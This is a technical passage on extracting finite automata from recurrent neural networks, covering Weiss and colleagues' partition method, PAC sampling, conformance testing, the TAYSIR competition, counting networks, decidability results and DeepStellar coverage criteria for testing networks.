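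2. At every vector, compare the network's classification with that of the hypothesis. If they differ, this is a *classification conflict*, and the word that led there is a counterexample. Return it to L*.
3. Watch for a region that the exploration reaches a second time while the hypothesis is in a different state from the one paired with the region. This is a *partition conflict*. The hypothesis is minimal, so its two states cannot be equivalent, and a single region cannot stand for both.
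4. Resolve a partition conflict by running the network. Find a suffix on which the two hypothesis states give different answers, append it to each of the words that reached the region, and see how the network classifies the results. If the hypothesis is wrong on any of them, return that word as a counterexample. If it is right on all of them, the network really does treat the words differently and the region is too coarse. Split it and explore again.
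5. If the exploration ends without a conflict, accept the hypothesis.

Several regions may share one hypothesis state. This causes no conflict, because nothing requires the partition to be minimal.

The split uses a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups of points with a border, possibly curved, that leaves the widest possible gap between them. One group contains only the vector that caused the conflict, and the other contains the vectors that reached the region before it. Each split adds only one region, however many hidden numbers the network has, so the number of regions does not grow exponentially as it does in the grid method. Sometimes the SVM cannot separate the new vector from all the others, and those left on the new vector's side of the border can cause another conflict and split later.

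A partition this coarse has the opposite weakness, since it may reveal no conflict with a very small, wrong automaton. To guard against this, Weiss and colleagues give the method one word that the network accepts and one that it rejects, and test every hypothesis on both. They also make the first split much more aggressive than the later ones. This split picks the *d* dimensions in which the conflicting vectors are furthest apart and cuts the whole space at the midpoint of the gap in each. With *d* = 10, their usual setting, this gives up to 1,024 regions.

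The extended version of the work shows how much the extraction depends on such precautions. For regular languages, it replaces the two known words with 100 random words of up to 10 symbols. When Weiss and colleagues dropped the random words and cut only one dimension in the first split, most runs accepted the first hypothesis. The automata typically had about two states and agreed with their networks on only 54% to 75% of words. In another experiment, the final partitions had between 1,029 and 1,035 regions on average, of which only about five to eleven came from the SVMs and the rest from the first split.

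For the one-number network, L* proposes the parity automaton, and the exploration starts at *h* = 0, paired with the state "even". Reading a 1 leads to 0.95, which is in the same region but is paired with "odd", which is a partition conflict. The network rejects ε and accepts 1, as the parity automaton predicts, so the method splits the region. Because the vectors have only one dimension, the border falls halfway between them, at 0.475. The second exploration visits 0, 0.95 and 0.095 without a conflict, so the method accepts the two-state automaton.

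The 100 random words would not have helped, because the network classifies every word of up to 16 symbols correctly. With a partition as fine as the grid with 40 intervals, the exploration would have continued to seventeen 1s and found a classification conflict there, and L* would have used that word to build the 17-state automaton. Networks with many hidden numbers get a much finer first split than this one, but the method does not guarantee that it is fine enough.

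### What the method guarantees

Every counterexample is real, because the network has classified the word. For any two states in the final automaton, there are words on which the network behaved differently. A poor partition can therefore waste time or hide a counterexample, but it cannot add a state that the network's behaviour does not require. In the older methods, a poor partition could add such states, and they could remain even after minimisation.

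This answers part of Kolen's objection, because states are now distinguished by their continuations. The distance between hidden vectors affects only the search for counterexamples, though it can still mislead that search by putting vectors with different futures in one region, as it did at the border of 0.475.

Weiss and colleagues point out that the method does not guarantee that the automaton it accepts is equivalent to the network. Agreement between the hypothesis and the partition shows only that two approximations match. Even if the run is cut short, a tester can rely on the automaton's number of states as a lower bound on the size of any DFA that matches the network exactly. Such a DFA may have more states, so a coverage list built from the extracted automaton may leave out states where the network fails.

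### Results on regular languages

The method recovered each Tomita grammar in under two seconds in 2018, but these grammars are a weak test of the partition. In the extended version, Weiss and colleagues also ran L* using only random words for the equivalence queries, up to 1,000 per query. This also recovered all seven grammars, in about ten seconds each.

Another experiment used nine GRU networks trained on randomly generated languages over three symbols, whose minimal DFAs have 10 states. The networks had layers of 50, 100 or 500 hidden units, and each extraction was limited to 30 seconds. Eight of the nine extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and the ninth had 155. On random words of length 1,000, the automata agreed with their networks about 99.9% of the time. The size of the hidden state made little difference to accuracy.

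The full set of 2018 experiments covered 54 networks, half GRUs and half LSTMs, on languages with 5 or 10 states. In 36 runs, the method accepted an automaton for exactly the language the network had been trained on. Not all of the other 18 were failures of extraction, because a network can be almost perfect and still compute a slightly different language, which a larger automaton may describe better than the intended one. In one clear failure, the method accepted a two-state automaton from an LSTM trained on a five-state language. Weiss and colleagues suggest repeating such a run with a deeper first split if sampling shows that the automaton is too simple.

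Weiss and colleagues repeated this with 180 networks in the extended version. Where the networks had perfect test accuracy, the automata agreed with them on every sample, at every length up to 1,000. K-means did equally well on GRUs trained on the five-state languages. It was much less reliable on LSTMs, where average agreement ranged from about 65% to 98% depending on the language and network size. They leave the reason for this difference open.

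### Balanced brackets

A partition is most clearly useful when random words almost never belong to the language. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM to recognise balanced brackets among the letters a to z. The shortest word with two levels of nesting, (()), is one of 614,656 words of length 4 over these 28 symbols. The network and almost any hypothesis both reject nearly every random word, so sampling seldom reveals a difference between them.

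Each method had 400 seconds per network. No DFA can capture the whole language, but one can handle nesting up to a fixed depth.

| Network | Equivalence queries | Nesting depth reached | Agreement on training words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | partition | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | random words | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | partition | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | random words | 3 | 94.19% |

With the partition, the counterexamples were mostly plain nested brackets. Nearly every one let L* learn one more level of nesting, and each took about 1 to 14 seconds to find. Random sampling needed 33 seconds to find its second counterexample for the GRU and 231 seconds to find its third for the LSTM, and those words contained many irrelevant letters. K-means reached only about depth three.

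Near the end of the GRU run, the method returned a word that the network accepted even though its brackets were unbalanced. The network had made no errors on about 44,700 training words, which included brackets nested to depth 11. Weiss and colleagues conclude that the network had fitted peculiarities of the deeply nested training examples. L*'s next automaton included the mistake and no longer described balanced brackets to any depth.

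### When the network has learned something messier

Being this faithful to the network can make extraction slower and the automaton larger, as happened with an LSTM trained on another artificial language. Words in that language contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, each at least once, with letters scattered among them. The network was 100% accurate on 20,000 training words and 2,000 test words. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the correct automaton for the intended language. An extraction method that aimed to recover the language would have stopped there, but this one kept exploring for another 85 seconds and found that the network accepts "aca11", which has no 2, 3, 4 or 5. It then found more errors of the same kind, and the automaton had 118 states when time ran out at 400 seconds.

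Similarly, extraction from a GRU trained on simple bracketed lists produced an automaton with 441 states, and a network trained on email addresses yielded a large automaton and a series of misclassified words. Weiss and colleagues call such cases "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect test scores. These cases are partly useful to a tester, because each misclassified word is a bug and the automaton's growth is a sign that the network has not learned the intended rule. But an automaton with hundreds of states is hard to read, and extraction may end before the automaton describes the network well.

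The slow part is L* itself. With *k* states and *a* symbols, the table has *ka* + 1 rows, and each new column adds an entry to every row. In one experiment, Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from networks poorly trained on languages with 10 states and 10 symbols; average test accuracy was 74–79%. When the time limit rose from 50 to 1,000 seconds, the average automaton grew from 113–141 states to 728–830. At 830 states, a single new column can take 8,301 runs of the network. Every 1,000-second run spent at least 314 seconds on a single update of the table, while equivalence queries took less than 1.5 seconds on average. The longer limit raised agreement with the network on words of length 1,000 by only 3 to 5 percentage points, to 81–90%.

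Long counterexamples make this worse, so the method returns the shortest one it has found. Weiss and colleagues showed the effect with a GRU trained on three kinds of bracket. They drew candidate counterexamples of up to 100 symbols from the network's own predictions. The first counterexample had 57 symbols, and L* could not produce another hypothesis within the 400-second limit. When they capped the length at 10, L* produced 23 automata in the same time. They suggest replacing L* with a more efficient descendant, such as the TTT algorithm of 2014.

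### Later variants

Some later work changes how the partition is split. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud presented a simpler split at a conference in October 2025 and published it in 2026. When vectors *h*₁ and *h*₂ conflict, Wickramasinghe and colleagues put a flat border halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them. A point *x* lies on the border if

(*h*₂ − *h*₁) · (*x* − (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/2) = 0

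If a region contains a vector whose classification differs from the others, the border runs between that vector and the average of the others. Computing this border takes a few arithmetic operations, while an SVM has to be fitted to the data.

The tests covered the Tomita grammars and 20 other regular languages, with one LSTM and one GRU per language, each with a hidden size of 16, and a limit of ten seconds per extraction. The automaton matched the network for 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs. Extraction with SVMs was significantly slower for both kinds of network. Starting from k-means clusters instead of a single region reduced the number of splits, but the clustering took as long as the splits it avoided. The lowest agreement, 68%, was for an LSTM trained on the language of words whose fifth symbol from the end is 1. A DFA for that language needs 32 states to track the last five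 symbols, far more than any of the other languages needs.

Both networks trained on Tomita's grammar 5 were only 83% accurate. The extracted automata agreed with the networks completely, including on their errors, which is what a tester needs.

The matches are less conclusive than they look, because the search for counterexamples and the final comparison used words of the same lengths, up to 15 symbols for two-letter alphabets and 10 for three-letter ones. Both would have missed the fault in the one-number network, which first appears at 17 symbols.

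In *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning*, the same three researchers adapt the approach to automata that give each word a number instead of a yes or no. L* needs a row for every symbol after every state, so it can't handle inputs such as vectors of real numbers. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* avoids this by learning from recorded data instead of queries and using automata that can read an infinite alphabet.

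For nested languages such as balanced brackets, a grammar can cover every depth at once. In 2021 Barbot and colleagues extended L* to such grammars by turning each word into a tree. An opening bracket becomes a node with two branches, one for what is inside the brackets and one for the closing bracket and what follows. To find counterexamples, they searched the RNN's hidden states. Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, sample random trees instead, so their version needs only the network's answers. This let them apply it to a transformer, a network that processes a sequence without carrying a hidden state from symbol to symbol.

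Da Silva and Yovine's experiment also shows how the choice of queries can hide a fault. The 2021 method records badly nested words as rejected without running the network on them. It extracted the correct two-rule grammar from a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets. But when da Silva and Yovine ran the transformer on the 78 badly nested queries that the method had answered itself, the transformer accepted 33 of them. They then had the learner query the transformer on badly nested words too, and the transformer accepted 9,535 of 12,001.

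## Checking how faithfully the automaton matches the network

Neither partitions nor queries guarantee an automaton that matches the network, so a tester has to check the match separately. A single word that the two classify differently proves a mismatch, but agreement on every tested word doesn't prove a match, because there are infinitely many words and they can't all be tested.

The usual measure is fidelity. *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, 2019) defines it as the automaton's accuracy when the network's answers count as correct. Fidelity depends on how the tester draws the words, so the same automaton can score almost 100% on one set and little better than chance on another.

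### Three different comparisons

An extraction involves three languages: the one the automaton accepts, the one the network accepts and the one the network's makers intended. Papers report agreement between each pair, and these figures are easy to confuse. The one-number network described earlier shows how far the figures can differ. Its makers wanted it to accept every word with an odd number of 1s, but it accepts only those with at most 15. The table gives the share of uniformly random words on which each pair of languages agrees.

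| Comparison | 2 states, 20 symbols | 2 states, 40 symbols | 17 states, 20 symbols | 17 states, 40 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton with network | 99.89% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Network with intended language | 99.89% | 55% | 99.89% | 55% |
| Automaton with intended language | 100% | 100% | 99.89% | 55% |

The two-state automaton matches the intended language perfectly but does not reproduce the network's fault, while the 17-state automaton matches the network exactly, including the fault. Ranking them by agreement with the intended language would put the two-state automaton first, even though the 17-state one is more useful to a tester.

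The three figures are linked. When the automaton and the network both get a word wrong, they agree with each other, because there are only two possible answers. So

*d*(automaton, network) = *d*(automaton, intended) + *d*(network, intended) − 2*b*

where *d* is the share of words on which two of them disagree, and *b* is the share on which the automaton and the network are both wrong. If each is 95% accurate, their fidelity to each other can be anywhere from 90% to 100%. Two accuracy figures therefore can't replace a direct comparison.

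In Mayr's experiments, one LSTM gave the wrong answer on 43% of test words. Twenty extractions from it produced six different automata, and each was faithful to this inaccurate network, disagreeing with it on less than 5% of words. Another network had learned which sequences of actions are valid in an online shop. It made about one error in 16,000 test sequences, but it accepted a sequence in which the customer empties the shopping cart and then buys its contents. Most of the extracted automata correctly rejected that sequence, so they differed from the network and did not reveal its bug.

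### Checking with random words

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed an algorithm for extracting an automaton that is probably approximately correct (PAC) with respect to a network. It runs L* and replaces each equivalence query with a random sample, as Angluin had suggested for cases where nobody can compare the two languages exactly. The tester chooses a probability distribution over words, a tolerated error ε and a tolerated risk δ. At the *i*-th equivalence query, the tester draws

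*r*ᵢ = ⌈(1/ε)(*i* ln 2 − ln δ)⌉

words and runs each through the automaton and the network. Any disagreement is a counterexample for L*. If there is none, the algorithm accepts the automaton.

Suppose the automaton disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of words. Then the chance that *r*ᵢ independent draws all miss the disagreement is less than (1 − ε) to the power *r*ᵢ, and the formula for *r*ᵢ makes this at most δ/2ⁱ. Summed over all queries, these bounds are δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 and so on, which is at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm does not accept an automaton whose error is above ε. The sample has to grow with *i* because each further query is another chance to accept a bad automaton.

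For an error of 0.01 and a confidence of 0.99, the formula gives 530 words at the first query and 600 at the second. L* proposes the two-state automaton for the one-number network at its first query. That automaton and the network disagree on 1,160 of the 1,048,576 words of 20 symbols, or 0.11%. If the check samples uniformly from these words, the chance that all 530 miss the fault and the check accepts an automaton without it is 0.9989⁵³⁰, or about 0.56.

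The guarantee still holds, since an error of 0.11% is well within the tolerated 1%. Lowering ε to 0.001 would raise the first sample to 5,299 words and reduce the chance of missing the fault to about 0.3%. Changing the length of the words has a greater effect. At 40 symbols the automaton and the network disagree on 45% of words, so the first few draws will almost certainly reveal the fault, but no sample of words with 16 symbols or fewer can reveal it. The confidence figure is 0.99 in every case, as it covers the chance of an unlucky sample but not the chance that the tester chose unsuitable words.

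*Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks* (Zuurmond, 2024) reports both kinds of omission in one experiment. The network had learned a language like the earlier one of letters and ordered digits. With a tolerated error of 1%, the check accepted an automaton that returned to its initial state after an out-of-order digit instead of rejecting the word permanently. This error affected only 24 of 8,928 test words. The network itself misclassified 38 of the test words. When Zuurmond repeated the extraction 200 times, 119 runs produced the automaton for the original language, which makes none of these mistakes, and only five runs learned any of them.

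L* may never finish if the network's language is not regular. Mayr therefore stops it when the automaton has too many states or a membership query is too long. By then the latest automaton has failed its last check, but the result still says something about its error. If *k* of the *r* sampled words brought a disagreement, Mayr's bound puts the true rate of disagreement, with confidence 1 − δ, below

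(ln C(*r*, *k*) − ln δ) / (*r* − *k*)

where C(*r*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words out of *r*. One disagreement among 530 words gives a bound of about 2.1% at 99% confidence. An automaton that failed can therefore still be a usable approximation, provided that the tester reports this larger error and not the one originally asked for.

### Conformance testing

Conformance testing uses the structure of the automaton to choose test words, whereas random sampling ignores what L* has already learned about the network. *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) describes the classic form of conformance testing, the W-method, which Chow developed for testing programs. Each test word joins three parts.

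1. An access sequence, which leads from the initial state to some state of the automaton, plus one more symbol. Together these beginnings take every transition.
2. A middle part. The method uses every possible word of length 0 up to *m* − *n*, where *n* is the number of states in the automaton and *m* is the largest number of states that the network could need.
3. A distinguishing suffix from a set *W*. For any two states of the automaton, *W* contains a suffix that leads to acceptance from one and rejection from the other.

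The middle part can take the network to states that the automaton lacks. The suffix then tests whether the network behaves as the automaton predicts from the state the automaton has reached. If some DFA with at most *m* states describes the network exactly, and the network passes every test, the automaton is equivalent to the network. This is a proof, not a statistical estimate, but it depends entirely on *m* being large enough.

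For the two-state parity automaton, the access sequences are the empty word and 1, and adding a symbol gives 0, 1, 10 and 11. The empty word is the only suffix needed because one state accepts and the other rejects. If the tester assumes that the network needs at most *m* = 16 states, the middle parts have up to 14 symbols and the longest test has 16. The network passes every test, so the tester wrongly concludes that it is equivalent to the automaton. With *m* = 17, the tests extend to 17 symbols. The suite then contains 196,606 different words, and the only one that fails is 11 followed by fifteen more 1s.

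The tester had no obvious way to know that *m* should be 17. The intended language needs only two states, and Muškardin warns that the number of states in a specification is a poor guide to the number in the implementation, because bugs often add states. Choosing a very large *m* to be safe is seldom practical, since the number of middle parts grows exponentially. With the 28 symbols of the earlier bracket experiments, allowing for only five extra states requires nearly 18 million middle parts for every transition.

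Randomised versions take less time but don't provide the proof. The random-W method runs a fixed number of tests for each state of the automaton. Each test consists of that state's access sequence, a random middle part and a random suffix from *W*. The method therefore visits every known state, including states that uniformly random words would hardly ever reach. But it would help little at first on the one-number network, because both states of the parity automaton are within one symbol of the start and the rest of the test is a random word.

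Another version, which Muškardin calls the transition-focus oracle, favours symbols that move the automaton to a different state. If it picks such a symbol 80% of the time, its tests for the parity automaton consist mostly of 1s. About 26% of its 20-symbol words then end in a disagreement with the network, compared with 0.11% of uniformly random words. This works because the network's fault happens to depend on 1s, which change the state. The same preference would slow the search for a fault that depended on long runs of 0s.

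### Comparing the checks on the same networks

In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022), Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues compared conformance testing with the partition method of Weiss and colleagues and with PAC sampling. All three used L*, so any difference in the results came mainly from how each method searched for counterexamples. For each Tomita grammar, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units until it was 100% accurate on its training and validation data. They allowed 500 seconds for each extraction. The table shows the number of states in the final automaton, with the number of counterexamples found in brackets. Each row is a representative run.

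| Grammar | Partition | PAC sampling | Conformance testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (1) | 25 (4) | 46 (11) |
| 2 | 3 (2) | 8 (3) | 44 (11) |
| 3 | 5 (3) | 5 (3) | 3,945 (85) |
| 4 | 4 (1) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
| 5 | 5 (3) | 32 (6) | 4,953 (115) |
| 6 | 11,975 (67) | 318 (6) | 15,084 (121) |
| 7 | 2 (1) | 5 (1) | 33 (7) |

Conformance testing showed that six of the seven networks had not learned their languages perfectly, although the partition method had usually stopped at or near the size of the intended automaton. Even for grammar 1, whose language contains only words made of 1s, an automaton that matches the network needs at least 46 states. Recovering the Tomita grammars may therefore mean that the search for counterexamples ended too soon, although the earlier literature often treats it as evidence of a good extraction.

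Muškardin and colleagues measure accuracy by the number of states. This is reasonable up to a point, because L* adds a state only when the network's answers require one, so an automaton with 3,945 states must be closer to the size of the network's minimal DFA, if one exists, than an automaton with five. But the number of states does not measure fidelity, meaning how often either automaton agrees with the network on ordinary words.

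They recognised that size alone was not ideal, so they also tested more directly by trying to refute automata that the other methods had accepted. These automata came from networks trained on balanced brackets with limited nesting depth. PAC sampling, with an error of 0.001 and a confidence of 0.99, had found two counterexamples before accepting its automaton. The random-W method refuted that automaton after 15 tests, and needed 166 tests on average over six counterexamples. The transition-focus oracle needed between 1 and 14 tests for each counterexample, since only brackets should change the state in this language. The partition method had also accepted an automaton after two counterexamples. The random-W method found further counterexamples in under five seconds each, and the transition-focus oracle found them in a few hundredths of a second.

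If PAC sampling had kept the error below 0.001, it would take at least 1,000 random words from the same distribution, on average, to find a disagreement. The other tests found disagreements sooner because they used different words, which the guarantee does not cover. Muškardin concludes that the PAC figures can give a "false sense of security" when the tester does not know what inputs the network will receive in use.

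For grammar 3, both PAC sampling and the random-W method reached the intended five-state automaton in the third round. Finding a counterexample to it took 33,929 random words with sampling and 1,428 with the random-W method. After that, the random-W method needed between 4 and 124 tests for each new counterexample, and its automaton had grown to 431 states by the tenth round. Sampling needed more than 20,000 words for each of its next two counterexamples and stopped at 46 states.

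The first fault is the hardest to find because the automaton has no states near it. Once L* has processed a counterexample that exposes it, some access sequences lead into the faulty part of the network's behaviour, and short continuations reveal more errors. With an error of 0.001 and a confidence of 0.99, Angluin's formula requires only 6,685 words at the third query, far fewer than the 33,929 words, so a check with those settings would probably have accepted the five-state automaton.

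### Results from the TAYSIR competition

In these comparisons, the people who tested the networks had also trained them, but the 2023 TAYSIR competition, whose k-means baseline appeared earlier, gave teams networks they had not trained. In its yes-or-no track, the organisers measured error against the network's own answers on a hidden test set, even where they knew the true labels, because this is the comparison that matters for a tester. *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) describes the overall winning entry, which combined L* or a related algorithm with conformance testing. The table covers the track's ten recurrent networks and omits the eleventh network, a transformer.

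| Task | Network | Network's accuracy on its task | States in the winners' automaton | Automaton's error against the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elman | 99.8% | 7,708 | 7.5% |
| 2 | Elman | 99.8% | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | GRU | 100% | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | GRU | 99.9% | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | GRU | 100% | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | LSTM | 99.7% | 18 | 0.002% |
| 8 | GRU | 73.0% | none useful | 32.7% |
| 9 | Elman | 63.9% | about 200 | 0.7% |
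| 10 | GRU | 64.7% | about 1,500 | 1.5% |
| 11 | LSTM | 59.8% | about 500 | 0.8% |

The errors in the table come from the results Eyraud and colleagues published for the organisers. The winners' report gives 0.0002% for task 6, and its figures for tasks 1, 9, 10 and 11 are about a hundred times smaller than the organisers', apparently because it labels fractions as percentages.

The tiny automata for tasks 2 to 5 made no errors on the hidden test set, but when Muškardin and colleagues searched harder on task 2, they extracted an automaton with 10 states instead of 8. Similarly, the 18-state automaton for task 6 disagreed with its network on about two words in 100,000, but stronger testing found many counterexamples and the automaton grew substantially. They suspect that the network had learned a regular language imperfectly. The 18-state automaton is the better choice as a small replacement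 for the network, but a tester may learn more from the larger one, because its extra states come from words on which the network probably fails.

Task 1 went worse even though its network was 99.8% accurate. A 200-state automaton had an error of about 12%, and going up to 7,708 states reduced this only to 7.5%. The larger automaton agreed with the network on all 10,000 validation words the competitors had received, but they had also used those words as tests during the extraction, so the agreement was no evidence of how it would do on other words. The network was trained on a regular language, so the DFA for that language would have disagreed with it on only about 0.2% of the test words, far fewer than the extracted automaton did.

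The last four tasks show that a network's accuracy is a poor guide to whether an automaton can match it. Tasks 8 and 11 used the same data, real proteins that the network had to classify as enzymes or not. The LSTM was less accurate than the GRU but easier to approximate. For the GRU, the winners found no meaningful structure, and running L* for longer did not help. Two other entries and the organisers' baseline had exactly the same error on the GRU task, 32.698%, which suggests that they gave the same answer for every protein. The winners' automaton was barely better, at 32.677%. An automaton that matches the network this poorly is not useful, and a tester should not go on to use it.

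### Networks that can count

Some networks have no small automaton because they have learned to count. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, examine what different architectures can do under two restrictions: the network reads one symbol at a time with a fixed amount of computation for each, and its numbers have finite precision. An LSTM carries a memory cell *c* beside its hidden state and updates each number in it by

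*c*ₜ = *f*ₜ*c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ*c̃*ₜ

where the gates *f* and *i* lie between 0 and 1 and the proposed change *c̃* lies between −1 and 1. If both gates are at 1, the cell adds 1 whenever *c̃* is 1 and subtracts 1 whenever it is −1, so it works as a counter. A GRU instead takes a weighted average of its old value and a new one between −1 and 1. The result always stays in that range, so it cannot count upwards without limit in this way. The same division separates Elman networks with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged, from those with tanh. The ReLU networks can count and the tanh networks can't.

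A counter is enough to recognise the language aⁿbⁿ, in which a run of a's is followed by an equally long run of b's, but no DFA accepts exactly this language. *A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages* (2020) also states that, asymptotically, finite-precision LSTMs of this kind recognise only languages that counter machines can recognise. Counter machines are finite automata with a fixed number of counters.

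Training does produce such counters, but they are imperfect. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU with ten hidden units each on aⁿbⁿ with *n* up to 100. The LSTM was right up to *n* = 256, then began to reject the correct word and accept the one with an extra b. Its gates did not quite reach 1, so each step up or down was slightly off and the errors accumulated, much as they do in the one-number network. The GRU accepted words with an extra b once *n* passed 38, which was within the range of its training data.

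Any DFA that matches this LSTM up to *n* = 256 needs at least 257 states to remember the number of a's. If extraction stops with fewer states, the automaton can't count as far as the network, and a tester could mistake this limit for the network's. A DFA that counted perfectly to 1,000 could also mislead the tester, because it would not reproduce the network's drift.

Strictly speaking, no network on a real computer can count forever. A 32-bit floating-point number that rises in steps of 1 stops increasing at 2²⁴, about 16.8 million, so the network's language is still regular. Definitions of finite precision differ on whether to take this limit into account. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) cites Weiss and colleagues for the result that ReLU networks can simulate counter machines, and Korsky and colleagues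 for the result that finite-precision ReLU networks are equivalent to DFAs. The two results are compatible if the first allows a counter to grow without limit and the second does not.

### What no algorithm can check

Marzouk and de la Higuera also ask whether a better algorithm could compare a network with an automaton exactly, and find that the answer depends on the assumptions. Most of their theorems are about language models, which give each word a number instead of a yes or no, and they compare these models with weighted or probabilistic automata.

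| Problem | Assumptions about the network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network give every word the same number as the automaton? | One hidden layer, ReLU, exact rational arithmetic; the numbers need not be valid probabilities | Undecidable |
| The same question over a finite set of words | As above | EXP-hard |
| Does a given DFA accept any word to which the network gives at least a certain number? | As above | Undecidable |
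| Approximate the largest difference on any single word | Any computable activation function; the numbers are valid probabilities | Decidable |
| The same approximation over a finite set of words | As above | NP-hard |

"Undecidable" means no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. An EXP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem.

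The undecidability results rely on a construction by Siegelmann and Sontag, who showed that an RNN with exact arithmetic can simulate any computer program. A similar argument uses a network that answers yes or no. The network runs one step of a program for each symbol it reads, and accepts a word exactly when the program has halted by the end of the word. The program never halts if and only if the network is equivalent to a one-state automaton that rejects every word. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, so none can decide this equivalence for every such network.

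This construction stores the program's memory in the digits of a single number, so it needs unlimited precision. Weiss and colleagues calculate that one version of it exceeds the precision of a 32-bit number after about 15 symbols. The proofs also cover only simple ReLU networks, and *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), which presents the same results, leaves LSTMs and GRUs to future work. A network on a real computer has finitely many states, so undecidability is not the obstacle there, but it usually has far too many states to step through.

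The decidable case relies on probabilities that add up to 1. An algorithm can list words until the remaining ones have almost no probability under either model, so the models can barely differ on any of them. The NP-hardness result is more relevant in practice, because Marzouk and de la Higuera say that it extends easily to LSTMs and to finite precision. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network that treats each word of 0s and 1s as an assignment of false or true to the variables. Computing the largest difference between this network and a certain automaton then determines whether any assignment makes the formula true. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ such words, and no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

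## Using the automaton's states and transitions as the list of things to cover

A tester who has checked an extracted automaton against its network can measure a test suite's coverage as the share of the automaton's states and transitions that the suite reaches. The main coverage tools for RNNs instead divide up the hidden states and count the regions directly, without running L* or checking fidelity. They were designed this way to test networks that process speech and images, where the input is a stream of real numbers with no alphabet from which L* could build queries, and the hidden state may hold thousands of numbers.

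### From hidden states to a Markov chain

Du, Xie and colleagues introduced this approach for speech recognition in *DeepCruiser* in 2018. The following year, they revised it in *DeepStellar* and applied it to both speech and images. The 2019 construction has four steps.

1. Run the trained network on its training data and record the hidden vector after every step.
2. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the recorded vectors vary most. Keep the first *k* directions, so that each vector shrinks to *k* numbers.
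3. Cut the range of each of these numbers into *m* equal intervals, which gives *m*ᵏ boxes. Every box that the training data visit becomes a state.
4. Count the recorded moves between boxes and turn the counts into probabilities.

The probability of moving from box *s* to box *t* is

*P*(*s*, *t*) = (recorded moves from *s* to *t*) / (all recorded moves out of *s*)

The result is a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC), which is a set of states with a probability for each move from one to another. PCA avoids the state explosion of the earlier grids. The speech recogniser in the 2018 experiments, Mozilla's DeepSpeech 0.3.0, has a hidden vector of 2,048 numbers, but keeping three directions and dividing each into ten intervals gives only 1,000 boxes. The training data produced vectors in 553 of them. However, two vectors in the same box can differ greatly in the 2,045 discarded directions, some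 of which may affect the output.

A DTMC holds much less information than a DFA, because its transitions carry no input symbols and its states don't indicate outputs. For example, suppose a tester records the one-number network described earlier on every word of up to 16 symbols and splits the range of *h* in two at 0.5. In the resulting chain, each half leads to itself and to the other half with probability ½ each. A network that switched halves on every 0 instead of every 1 would produce the same chain, and so would one that gave the opposite answer on every word.

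*DeepCruiser* had kept some of this information. Its model is a Markov decision process, which has a separate set of probabilities for each kind of input, and it groups inputs into boxes as it does hidden states. But it has no outputs either, and the same box and input can still lead to several boxes. With 20 intervals, the one-number network is in the same box after nine 1s as after eleven, but reading another 1 takes it to a different box in each case. The 2019 version dropped the inputs. In *A Quantitative Analysis Framework for Recurrent Neural Network*, a companion paper on the tool, Du, Xie and colleagues mention labelling each transition with the input that triggers it as future work.

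With a DFA, the tester can pick an uncovered transition and read off a word that takes it. With a DTMC, the tester can only find out what an input covers by running the network on it and checking which boxes the hidden vectors fall into.

### The coverage criteria

*DeepStellar* defines five criteria. Let *A* be the set of boxes that the training data visit and *B* the set that the tests visit.

**Basic state coverage** is the share of the training boxes that the tests also visit:

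|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A*|

**Weighted state coverage** gives each box *s* a weight *w*(*s*):

Σ *w*(*s*) over *A* ∩ *B*, divided by Σ *w*(*s*) over *A*

By default, a box's weight is the share of recorded vectors that fall in it, so frequently visited boxes count for more. Du and colleagues also tried inverted weights, which favour rarely visited boxes.

***n*-step boundary coverage** looks outside the training data. The distance between two boxes is the number of grid steps between them, added up over the *k* directions. If *C*ₙ is the set of boxes that the training data never visit but that lie within *n* steps of one they do, the coverage is

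|*B* ∩ *C*ₙ| / |*C*ₙ|

**Basic transition coverage** compares moves. If *D* is the set of moves between boxes in the training data and *E* the set in the tests, it is

|*D* ∩ *E*| / |*D*|

**Weighted transition coverage** does the same with a weight for each move, which by default is its probability in the chain.

The choice of weights alone can change how thorough a test suite appears. Du and colleagues measured 100 recordings that an older version of DeepSpeech, 0.1.1, had transcribed correctly. On a grid with three directions and ten intervals, the recordings reached 67.9% of the states. Weighted coverage was 99.7% with the default weights and 3.0% with the inverted ones. These figures are consistent because the recordings visited nearly all the common states and missed many of the rare ones. However, a report that gives only one of them could make the suite look almost complete or almost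 worthless.

### How the grid changes the percentage

The grid matters even more than the weights. The table shows what the same 100 recordings covered on three grids.

| Directions, intervals | States | States covered | Transitions | Transitions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 10 | 595 | 67.9% | 13,643 | 23.5% |
| 6, 10 | 65,550 | 13.7% | 2,567,944 | 0.8% |
| 6, 20 | 1,373,236 | 1.7% | 23,057,145 | 0.1% |

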